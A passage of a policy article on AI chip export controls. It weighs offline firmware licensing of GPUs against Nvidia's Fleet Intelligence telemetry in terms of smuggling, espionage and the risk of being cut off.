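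Supporters have a stronger argument about smuggling. A shipment can contain as many as 10,000 GPUs, according to a researcher whom Transformer interviewed, and the shell company that bought them often disappears. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* cites reports of at least eight Chinese networks with deals worth more than $100 million each. Location checks can reveal that chips are missing but don't stop them from working. If chips needed licenses to run, the final buyer would have to keep obtaining licenses through false applications or break the lock, so there would be less reason to smuggle.

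Supporters can answer the fear of spying by arguing that offline licensing needs very little information. Under Petrie's firmware design, an owner could email the regulator a list of device numbers and load the licenses by hand. The chips would not have to connect to the issuer or report what they were computing. A regulator could ask for the owner's location and purpose, but the mechanism doesn't depend on either. The security blocks do send out random numbers, and a suspicious owner might worry that these could hide data.

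Offline licensing could therefore reveal less to the issuer than Fleet Intelligence reveals to Nvidia, which receives continuous readings from each customer. A government worried about espionage might reasonably prefer offline licensing, but one worried about being cut off would prefer Fleet Intelligence, because the chips would keep running even if Nvidia or the United States turned against that government.
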